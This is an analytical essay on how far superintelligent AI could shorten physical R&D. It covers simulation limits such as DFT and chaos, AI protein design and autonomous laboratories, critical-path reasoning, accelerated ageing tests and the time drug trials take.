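| The same, but wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 38 |
| Yes or no, with a 1% chance of yes | 0.08 | 250 |
| Building one candidate at a time | 0.00002 at first | 500,000 on average |

How much reasoning helps depends on whether one experiment can rule out many candidates. In the ideal case, where each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates, reasoning that cuts a million candidates to a thousand reduces the number of tests from about 20 to 10. If engineers can learn about a design only by building it, the same cut saves an average of 499,500 tests, and the search is hopeless unless someone first shortens the list.

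### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles in each period d, an initial error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error E after a time

t = d × log₂(E / e₀)

In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially, so measuring that state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times. If errors double every day, that is ten days. A superintelligence with perfect equations would face the same limit, because it would still lack exact information about the starting state.

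Chaos is a serious obstacle to building things mainly where a machine depends on the exact course of something turbulent or alive. The average pressure and temperature of a glass of water are easy to predict, even though nobody can predict the path of one of its molecules for long. Engineers also choose designs that stay close to their intended behaviour when disturbed.

### Why matter is hard to simulate

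The basic physical laws that govern most machines are known. The Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, in principle gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, apart from small corrections. These energies determine which molecules hold together and how fast they react. So chemists test new molecules in the laboratory largely because nobody can finish the calculations that would predict how they behave.

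The calculation is hard because electrons repel each other, so a program can't treat them one at a time. It has to work with a wavefunction, which describes all the electrons together and depends on three coordinates for each one. If the program stores the wavefunction at just ten points along each coordinate, it needs 10⁶ numbers for helium, which has two electrons, and 10³⁰ for water, which has ten. Chemists have much more efficient methods, but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*.

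Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the wavefunction. It uses the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The energy of the electrons is

E = T + V + J + Eₓ꜀

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have the same density as the real ones but don't interact. V is the energy of the attraction between the nuclei and the electrons, and J is the energy of the classical electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. Eₓ꜀, the exchange-correlation energy, is everything else, mainly quantum effects that keep electrons apart. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the resulting field, and repeats with the new density until the density stops changing.

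Density functional theory (DFT) would be exact if anyone knew the formula for the exchange-correlation energy, Eₓ꜀, in terms of the electron density. Nobody does, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. Semi-local approximations need the least computation because they use only the density around each point. Hybrid approximations add some information from wavefunctions and are usually more accurate.

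| Method | Growth of cost with size N | Effect of doubling the size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | exponential | roughly squares the cost |
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard for small molecules | N⁷ | 128 times the cost |
| DFT, hybrid | N⁴ or steeper | at least 16 times |
| DFT, semi-local | N³ | 8 times |
| Simple formulas for the forces between nearby atoms | N | 2 times |

With a computer a thousand times faster, a chemist could run semi-local DFT on a system ten times larger, but coupled cluster on one only 2.7 times larger. The table covers only known methods, and superintelligent AI might well find better algorithms.

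Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, so small energy errors matter. Chemists aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. The output of a DFT calculation doesn't show how large its error is. For small molecules, a chemist can check the result against a coupled cluster calculation, but for larger systems they usually have to check it against a measurement. Luise and colleagues write that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

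### What machine learning has changed

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing Eₓ꜀. They used about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with computationally demanding wavefunction methods that agree with experiment to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of chemical test problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, which is lower than that of the best hybrid approximations. The computation it requires still grows with system size like that of semi-local DFT.

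This is an advance because, for decades, greater accuracy had required more computing time. But an error of 2.8 kcal/mol in a single energy barrier would still put the reaction rate wrong by a factor of about 110. The figure also covers only main-group chemistry, which leaves out transition metals such as iron. Skala doesn't model dispersion, a weak attraction between molecules, so the team adds a standard correction for it. The team found that accuracy keeps improving with more training data, so the error can probably be reduced further.

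Other groups have tried to reduce the computation that simulations need. A learned interatomic potential is a neural network, trained on DFT results, that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them without calculating what the electrons do. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of more than 140 million DFT calculations, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. Most earlier sets contained small, uncharged organic molecules. The OMol25 calculations took billions of hours of processor-core time. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of general-purpose potentials trained partly on these data.

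A potential that imitated DFT perfectly would still have DFT's errors, and actual potentials may also go wrong on kinds of matter unlike their training data. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) notes that researchers had trained most of the potentials used for molecular crystals on isolated molecules, which contain little information about how molecules pack together. To address this, the dataset provides structures from over 230,000 simulated crystals. Levine and colleagues warn that low average errors on familiar data don't show whether a potential is useful for practical chemistry. Potentials therefore work best where researchers have already done many calculations, and the most novel designs are likely to lie outside that range.

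Simulations also take serial time. To follow moving atoms, a program has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and each step depends on the one before. If a step takes a millisecond to compute, simulating a microsecond takes 12 days, and simulating a full second takes about 32,000 years. Shortcuts exist for some problems, but this step-by-step method can't simulate a year of a material's aging.

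### What protein design shows

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can work out that shape directly from the Schrödinger equation. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive founded in 1971 that by then held about 170,000 measured structures, and on the sequences of related natural proteins. AlphaFold has made many experiments unnecessary, but only because biologists had already spent decades measuring structures, and molecular manufacturing has no comparable archive.

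Designing new proteins is a harder test of prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can do this by reasoning and writing code. Specialised programs had mostly done this work before. The aim was to make binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five targets and marked where to bind. The model wrote code to design the shapes, and specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose candidates. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

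The success rate varied a lot by target. The Taiwanese news report *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) lists 18 binders for the easiest target and one for the hardest. Redesigning the sequences of existing binders worked better for some targets, with 75 successes out of 88 for one but only 8 out of 59 for another. The tests measured only binding. Nobody yet knows whether the new proteins are stable, bind to other things or would work as drugs.

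AI has done better than 11%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026) reports that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, gave a rate of 19%, though rates on different targets aren't strictly comparable. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models that could run a range of specialised programs. They worked for one or two days at a time with no human input into the designs. Of their 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound, or 27%. Trade publication eWeek gives 10% to 15% as typical for the industry.

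These rates are strong evidence that prediction can replace a large share of the tests. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early computational projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. If one design in 10,000 works, a laboratory needs to test about 30,000 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 11% work, it needs to test 26, and if 27% work, it needs to test ten.

But most designs still failed, and nobody could reliably tell in advance which ones. Even among the designs that Claude ranked first for each target, only 49% bound. Shanehsazzadeh also tested how well prediction programs could pick out the binders in an older set of 3,532 designs. The best combination scored 0.66, where 1 means ranking every binder above every failure and a random order would score about 0.1. For one of the 15 targets, no design worked. A superintelligence would presumably do much better,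 but these results come from a field with unusually plentiful measurements.

The failure rate matters much more for a machine with many new parts. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, each with a 27% chance of working. If engineers assemble it without testing anything, the chance that all ten parts work is about two in a million. If they can test parts separately, trying 20 designs for each part (200 tests in all) gives them a 98% chance of finding a working version of every part. But some parts can only be tested inside the complete machine. Better prediction would help a great deal in that case, since raising each part's chance to 95% would give the untested machine a 60% chance of having ten working parts.

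## How many experiments can be run at once

If a project needs 200 tests that each last a week, a laboratory that can run them all at once finishes in a week, while one that can run only one at a time needs almost four years. So engineers who can't reduce the number of tests by reasoning can still save time by raising experimental throughput. How far they can raise it depends on a loop of four stages: proposing a test, making the sample or device, measuring it, and interpreting the result, which suggests the next test.

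### The research loop

AI has sped up the first stage most. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic model access to a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals. They asked it for a solar-cell material that was cheap, non-toxic and untried. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, the model searched the database, rejected its first choice because the reaction that makes it releases too little energy, and chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. It also wrote a plan for making the compound. Pires and colleagues note that checking a synthesis requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

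The speed of the second stage, making the sample, depends on the equipment and on the process itself. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, bake them into compounds and identify the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run. Mixing a sample takes nine minutes. For a recipe that needs 1,000 °C, the furnace takes about three hours to heat up and holds that temperature for four more, and the sample has to cool before a robot picks it up. AI doesn't make the furnace faster, but it did reduce the amount of baking needed. The software recorded which compounds the ingredients formed on the way to each product, and dropped recipes that would form compounds already known not to lead to the product. This cut the list of possible recipes by up to 80%.

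The third stage depends on how many instruments there are and how long each reading takes. The A-Lab identifies a powder by how it scatters X-rays. A scan takes eight minutes, so its one X-ray machine could handle 180 samples a day if it never stopped. Its four furnaces hold a total of 32 samples. In practice the laboratory tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

Interpretation, the fourth stage, is mostly thinking, so AI ought to speed it up as much as the first. The A-Lab's software analysed the X-ray patterns by itself, but other chemists disputed its conclusions. The A-Lab team originally reported 41 new materials from 58 attempts, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two thirds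 were probably known compounds in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random, whereas the software had predicted compounds in which each kind has its own positions.

In January 2026, the A-Lab team's *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) removed one compound that had been in the software's training data and classed four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57. The team explained that it had meant "new" to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the A-Lab counted a partly disordered version of its target as a success. That may be good enough for someone who only wants a usable powder. But a laboratory that misidentifies its products will plan its next experiments on false information. More thought won't always prevent this, because two different structures can scatter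 X-rays almost identically, and telling them apart then requires another instrument.

People still loaded the A-Lab's ingredients and containers, refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and fixed faults. They also rechecked the X-ray analyses by hand after the run. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. Sisson also reports that the A-Lab now goes through the loop about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots don't make a furnace heat faster, so most of that gain presumably comes from handling many samples at once and working all night.

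### Thirty thousand mixtures in six rounds

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a larger test of the same idea on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made them in plastic plates with 384 small wells, and GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the total at over 36,000. The cost of a gram of the test protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 to $422.

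The search produced only part of the improvement. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that had reported the $698 record. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The robots normally put a fixed amount of each into every well, and that amount was less than the old recipe used. On the published figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $390 less than a litre of the old one, and those two ingredients account for more than four fifths of the saving. The search probably contributed more to the other half of the improvement, a 27% rise in protein yield per litre.

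Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and ran the final tests in small tubes by hand. The results may not carry over fully to other proteins. The team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others and detected nine of them.

The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of incubation. The whole project took six months, although the last three rounds took only two months. Most of the time therefore went to work other than incubation, and a better-equipped laboratory could probably have run the same six rounds in a few weeks.

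Some other recent projects needed far fewer tests. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents operate a machine that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work. After 18 experiments, they found that the films crystallise only above a sharp temperature threshold and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. People chose the material and set up the automated equipment.

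The Chinese news report *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) describes a Duke University team that grows semiconductors a few atoms thick. Students expected to spend months adjusting the furnace, but an AI chose settings based on published papers and the limits of the team's equipment, and the material grew on the first attempt. Wang Haozhe, the team's leader, calls the process a collaboration because people still play an important part. This single success doesn't show how often the approach would work.

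R&D World reported in 2026 on AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for a robot. The robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments.

### Running tests together or in turn

Takahara's threshold is a convenient problem for comparing tests run one at a time with tests run all at once. Suppose a film crystallises only above a certain temperature, which could lie in any of 1,024 narrow bands. Each test shows whether the threshold is above or below the temperature tested.

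An experimenter who runs one test at a time can start in the middle, keep the half that contains the threshold, and repeat. Halving 1,024 bands ten times leaves one, so ten tests are enough. An experimenter who has to run every test at once must test all 1,023 boundaries between bands. Only the highest temperature that failed and the lowest that worked are needed to locate the threshold, but the experimenter can't know beforehand which two tests those will be.

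There are also options in between. With r rounds of m tests each, the experimenter can distinguish (m + 1)ʳ bands.

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Tests in total | Time, at one week per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 week |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |

One extra week saves 961 tests. Suppose instead that the laboratory can run 1,000 tests in total. One round of 1,000 distinguishes 1,001 bands, two rounds of 500 distinguish about 251,000, and ten rounds of 100 distinguish about 10²⁰. Running the tests one at a time would in theory distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bands, but no thermometer could be that precise. In practice, a few large rounds work nearly as well because most of the precision lost is useless.

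When an experiment has many variables, even a large round tests only a very small fraction of the possible combinations. For example, 20 ingredients at three possible concentrations each give about 3.5 billion mixtures, and 36,000 tests cover about 0.001% of them. GPT-5 therefore had to use each round to decide which small part of the possible combinations to test next.

The threshold problem favours testing in turn because each result shows where to look next. Testing in turn helps much less in some other searches. If protein designs succeed independently 11% of the time and failures give no information about the other designs, 26 designs tested together are as likely to include a success as 26 tested in turn. The only advantage of testing in turn is that the remaining designs don't need to be tested after the first success. In other projects, parallel tests can't replace successive rounds.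 If each of five machines has to make the parts for the next, the project needs at least five rounds even if the laboratory can run a million tests at once.

Large rounds also multiply mistakes. In GPT-5's first round of 7,502 mixtures, measurements of identical mixtures on the same plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff had to change several solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately.

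### The Human Genome Project

The best case for optimism about throughput is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. By late 1998 its laboratories had finished less than a tenth, but in June 2000 they announced a draft covering about 90%. Filling gaps and correcting errors took until April 2003.

Much of the Human Genome Project's gain in speed came from better instruments. Older machines separated DNA fragments in slabs of gel that technicians prepared by hand. Newer ones used bundles of thin glass tubes and refilled the gel automatically, and the laboratories bought hundreds of them. By 2000 the project was reading about 1,000 letters of DNA a second, day and night.

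Sequencing the human genome was unusually well suited to running many experiments at once. A machine could read about 500 letters at a time, so reading every letter five times took around 30 million reads. Almost none of them depended on the result of another, the same kind of machine could do them all, and computers could order the pieces by matching their overlaps. The planners also knew that the genome existed, whereas someone searching for a new material may be looking for something that doesn't. Still, more than a decade passed between the first commercial sequencing machines and the ones that made the final surge possible. Superintelligent AI could presumably shorten the development of such machines, though engineers would still have to build and test each new one.

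### Common tests and scarce instruments

Fields that make many small samples with standard equipment resemble the genome project most. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) reports a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. Experiments that need a different arrangement of equipment each time are harder to run in large numbers, but that may soon change. *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand* (Chu, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at MIT that can rearrange its own optical equipment.

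Some fields depend on a few large instruments. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took 14 years from approval in 1994 to its first beam in 2008, and no other machine collides protons at such high energies. Physicists would have to wait for a new collider to test any idea that needs higher energies. In late 2024 astronomers requested about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope, roughly nine times what was available, and a year has fewer than 9,000 hours. The world also has only a handful of reactors for testing how materials withstand intense neutron radiation, and it lost one in 2018 when Norway's Halden reactor closed after about 60 years.

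AI can help choose the most useful observations and get more out of old data. Better scheduling helps less. If an instrument is already in use 80% of the time, a perfect schedule can raise its output by at most a quarter, and any further increase requires building another instrument.

Synchrotrons, accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, are an intermediate case because one machine can serve many experiments at once. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors who work at MAX IV, a Swedish synchrotron. Robots can prepare samples for a synchrotron much faster than people can build another one.

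Molecular manufacturing and Dyson swarms do not require a collider, so the scarcest instruments probably matter less for them than for fundamental physics. Scarce equipment is more of a constraint on new computer chips, since testing one at full scale may require time on a production line that cost billions of dollars.

### What a hundredfold increase would take

The A-Lab's figures give a rough idea of what it would take to raise throughput a hundredfold without changing the method.

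| | A-Lab's 17-day run | A hundred times as many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per day | 21 | 2,100 |
| X-ray machines | 1 | 12, running without a break |
| Furnaces | 4 | about 130, each baking two full loads a day |
| Faults for people to fix | about 1 a day | about 80 a day |

The last row assumes that 3.9% of samples run into a fault, the A-Lab's average rate over 18 months. One student with a laptop can deal with a fault a day, but 80 a day would need a maintenance crew or robots that can repair other robots. The larger lab would need fewer than a hundred times as many X-ray machines and furnaces as the A-Lab only because the A-Lab didn't use its own to capacity. It would also need a building with enough power and ventilation for 130 furnaces, and enough powders and containers for 2,100 samples a day.

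Materials also limit how many biology experiments can be run at once. The wells in Ginkgo's 580 plates held a little over a litre of cell extract in total. Running a hundred times as many experiments would take 58,000 plates and about 110 litres of extract. Ginkgo grew the bacteria for its extract in 5-litre vessels. Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Replacing the remaining staff with AI would therefore cut the cost only slightly.

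Fitting more tests into the same space is cheaper than copying the whole laboratory. Later DNA sequencers did this by reading millions of fragments side by side on a piece of glass. But changing the size or shape of a test can change its result. GPT-5's cheapest mixture yielded about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the 384-well plates, probably because it got less oxygen in the plates. Someone who used only the plates could easily have chosen a different mixture as the best.

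Superintelligent AI might find much better ways to shrink tests without invalidating their results. But whatever the design, a laboratory could not run extra tests until manufacturers had supplied the instruments and builders had installed them. The wait would depend on how quickly industry could make the equipment.

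## Physical processes that take a fixed time

A laboratory with unlimited equipment still has to wait a year for a test that takes a year. How much that delays the project depends on what must happen before and after the test. In the late 1950s, Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed a way to calculate this. A planner lists every task, how long it takes and which other tasks must finish first, then finds the sequence of dependent tasks that takes the most time. This sequence is called the critical path, and the project can't finish any faster than it does.

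Suppose a team wants to build a pump with a new kind of plastic seal.

| Task | Can start after | Thinking (months) | Physical work and waiting (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the pump | – | 10 | 0 |
| Age the seal material | the design | 1 | 12 |
| Build a prototype | the design | 10 | 6 |
| Run the prototype with aged seals | the ageing and the building | 3 | 6 |

The chain of tasks that includes building the prototype takes 35 months and the chain that includes ageing the seals takes 32, so the project takes 35. If superintelligent AI cut the thinking time to zero, the prototype chain would take 12 months and the ageing chain 18, so the project would take 18. Applying Amdahl's law only to the original critical path, the prototype chain, would give an estimate of 12 months.

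Building the prototype faster would now save no time, because the project would still have to wait for the ageing test on the seals. Cutting that test from 12 months to 6 would save six months, but cutting it further would save no more time unless the prototype was also ready sooner. A slow step that causes no delay today can therefore determine how long a project takes once the thinking is done faster.

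### Why some steps are slow

| Cause | Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological rates | A gut bacterium divides in rich broth | 20 minutes |
| | A human cell divides in a dish | 1 day |
| | A laboratory mouse grows old | 2 to 3 years |
| Heat and diffusion | Ordinary concrete reaches its rated strength | 28 days |
| | A quartz crystal for electronics grows | a month or more |
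| Wear and radiation damage | LED makers run their standard test for dimming | at least 6,000 hours, or 8 months |
| | Neutrons make a power reactor's steel vessel brittle | decades |
| Travel in space | Voyager 2 flew from Earth to Neptune | 12 years |
| | The MESSENGER probe went from launch to orbit around Mercury | 6.6 years |

Some of these times are much easier to shorten than others. Heat speeds up most chemical reactions but kills cells. A solid block's cooling time grows with the square of its thickness, so a block half as thick cools in a quarter of the time. Radiation damage depends largely on the total dose, so reactor operators hang steel samples closer to the core, where the samples receive their dose faster than the vessel wall does.

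Travel time depends mostly on fuel. A direct route from Earth to Mercury takes about three and a half months, but a probe arrives so fast that it needs a lot of fuel to stop. MESSENGER saved fuel by making six flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury, and its trip took 6.6 years. More powerful propulsion could have eliminated most of that time.

### Ten years of ageing in 38 days

Engineers rarely wait for a product to wear out at its normal pace. If people press a switch ten times a day, 20 years of use is 73,000 presses, which a machine pressing once a second can complete in about 20 hours. Engineers can also test many units at once. A thousand units running for 1,000 hours each give a million hours of operation in total, which is enough to estimate how often random faults occur. But this test doesn't reveal that a part wears out after 5,000 hours, because no unit has run for that long.

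For slow chemical changes, such as plastic becoming brittle, the usual method is heat. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889 that the rate of a reaction depends on temperature as

rate = A exp(−E / kT)

Here E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must get over in order to react. T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and A is a constant for the reaction. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration:

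acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose the seal will work at 25 °C (298 K), the engineers age it at 85 °C (358 K), and E is 0.7 electronvolts. The seal then ages about 96 times faster in the oven, so 38 days there represent ten years of use.

That answer is very sensitive to E. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts, the acceleration factor is only 26, and the same 38 days correspond to 2.7 years. Engineers estimate E by running the test at several temperatures, which takes longer because cooler ovens give results more slowly.

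The formula also assumes that heat speeds up the same reaction that causes failure in normal use. A plastic seal that softens at 80 °C may leak within a day in an 85 °C oven, although it would never leak that way at room temperature, and the team would then reject a good seal. Passing a part that will fail in use is more dangerous. This can happen when a hot, dry oven drives out the moisture that would have corroded the part. It can also happen with many older transistors, in which one kind of damage from fast-moving electrons is worse in the cold.

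Superintelligent AI could help by working out which reactions matter and choosing a temperature that speeds up only those. But it would need data on how the material fails, which nobody has for a new material. Because of this uncertainty, the LED industry's rules let makers project a lamp's life to at most six times the length of the test, however well the curve fits.

### Surrogate measures in medicine

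Doctors can't speed up a patient's disease, but they can shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is one that worked. Lowering it doesn't help a patient immediately, but large trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes (Ellenberg 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*). Companies testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore don't have to wait to see whether it prevents strokes.

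Cancer trials often measure how long a tumour takes to start growing again. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of advanced breast cancer in which the median time until the disease progressed was 7.1 months, while median survival was 21.6 months. Measuring progression gives results sooner, but it was misleading for the drug bevacizumab. According to *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*, regulators approved the drug for breast cancer after one trial showed that it delayed progression. Later trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and more side effects, and regulators revoked the approval. According to the same article, measuring progression instead of survival typically saves only about 11 months.

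Blood pressure became a reliable surrogate for stroke because earlier researchers had waited to see which patients had strokes. Shaywitz (2026) argues in *AI in Drug R&D* that someone has to collect both an early measurement and the later outcome before anyone can trust the link between them. He adds that a validated surrogate helps a company's competitors as much as the company that paid for it, so firms have little reason to develop one.

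That is partly a problem of institutions. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. She thinks the science was good enough and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation. An AI with access to the pooled data could presumably have done the analysis in days. The result would be less reliable for a drug that acts in a wholly new way, because the surrogate might no longer predict the outcome.

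### Where ten years of drug trials go

Drug development is a good test case because the industry keeps records of its delays. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives these times for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 |
| Phase II | See whether the drug seems to work | 3.6 |
| Phase III | Compare it with the alternative in many patients | 3.3 |
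| Review | Regulators decide | 1.3 |

The total is 10.5 years, and it has hardly fallen since. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, using data from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and analyses the industry.

Most of that time is probably not spent waiting for biology. IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) gave a slightly different total for 2024, 9.3 years, along with 15.9 months to recruit the patients for a trial and 17 months of gaps between trials. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* puts the recent median for the American regulator's review at 9.9 months. Together these allow a rough division:

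| Part of the 9.3 years | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 48 | 43% |
| Gaps between trials | 17 | 15% |
| Regulatory review | 10 | 9% |
| The rest, mainly treating and following patients | 37 | 33% |

This estimate is crude because the figures describe different sets of drugs, and doctors treat the first patients while they are still recruiting the last. The recruitment share could also be too low, since *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* found a median recruitment time of 26.2 months in published trials. Still, the estimate suggests that recruitment and administration take about two thirds of the time. Some of that can clearly shrink. The American regulator's median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let it charge companies for reviews, and reviews have since become faster.

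### What AI-designed drugs have shown by 2026

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine (2026), reports that the company usually chooses a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months, one to three years less than the 2.5 to 4 years that traditional methods take.

After that, the drug's development slowed. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* dates the choice of target to 2019 and the choice of candidate to February 2021. In 2025 Insilico published the results of a trial with 71 patients, and in July 2026 it announced Phase III. If all goes to plan, approval will come in September 2030, more than nine years after the company chose the candidate. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the early stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico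 Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

The company's schedule allows 26 months to recruit 320 patients, 13 months from the last recruit to the first results, three months to file for approval and six for the decision. (Proffitt's article gives September 2025 as the date the first patient joins, presumably a misprint for 2026.) Each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, so treatment accounts for a quarter of the four-year schedule. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each needs to recruit only one patient every four months. Ten times as many hospitals could in principle recruit everyone in under three months, which would cut the schedule to about two years without any new biology, though it would take money and a great deal of negotiation.

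AI might also save time by reducing the number of drugs that fail. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, according to Teslo, and a company that has to start again loses years. The evidence so far is mixed. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than comparable programmes. In Phase II they did no better than the comparable programmes, and too few have completed Phase III to compare. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full American approval. The closest, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, though people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverers relied partly on physics simulations.

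Shaywitz and his colleagues modelled equal improvements at each stage and found that raising the success rate around Phase II helped most. He cites an explanation for Phase II failures from Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro. She says AI has become good at designing molecules that hit a chosen target, but the target often turns out not to drive the disease. A superintelligence might choose targets much better, so the Phase II results of today's systems are weak evidence of what it could achieve. Trial schedules are better evidence, because testing even an excellent molecule would still mean recruiting the same patients and waiting the same 52 weeks, unless someone changed the trial.

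### Designing around the slow step

Designers might well get around a process that takes a fixed time, since they don't have to speed it up if another route avoids it. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that such bottlenecks are unavoidable, when AI would put more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has put into any topic so far.

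Concrete supports this view. Cement gives off heat as it hardens, and Hoover Dam's engineers estimated that the dam would take about 125 years to cool if workers poured it in one piece. So they poured it in separate blocks and ran cold water through more than 900 kilometres of pipe inside them. Heat then had to travel about a metre instead of a hundred, and the dam cooled in under two years. The 28 days that concrete takes to reach its rated strength aren't fixed either. Factories that make concrete beams warm them with steam and lift them out of the mould the next day.

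Osteoporosis is a harder case. Teslo reports that final trials of osteoporosis drugs usually follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough bones to break. She argues that better drugs won't make trials fast, since these trials are still long even though animal tests predict success unusually well for this disease and 84% of its Phase III trials succeed. Amodei thinks that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a big effect would go through much faster.

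A standard formula helps to judge between them. Let h be the fracture rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the old one. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial needs about

fractures = 31.4 / (ln h)²

A trial needs to record about 630 fractures to show that a drug cuts them by a fifth (h = 0.8). If 2% of patients on the old drug break a bone each year, a trial of 10,000 people takes three and a half years to record that many, which is close to what Teslo describes. A drug that halves the rate needs only 65 fractures, which the same trial would record in about five months. So Amodei is right that a much better drug would show its benefit much sooner. Osteoporosis drugs may have been easy to predict without being much better than their rivals.

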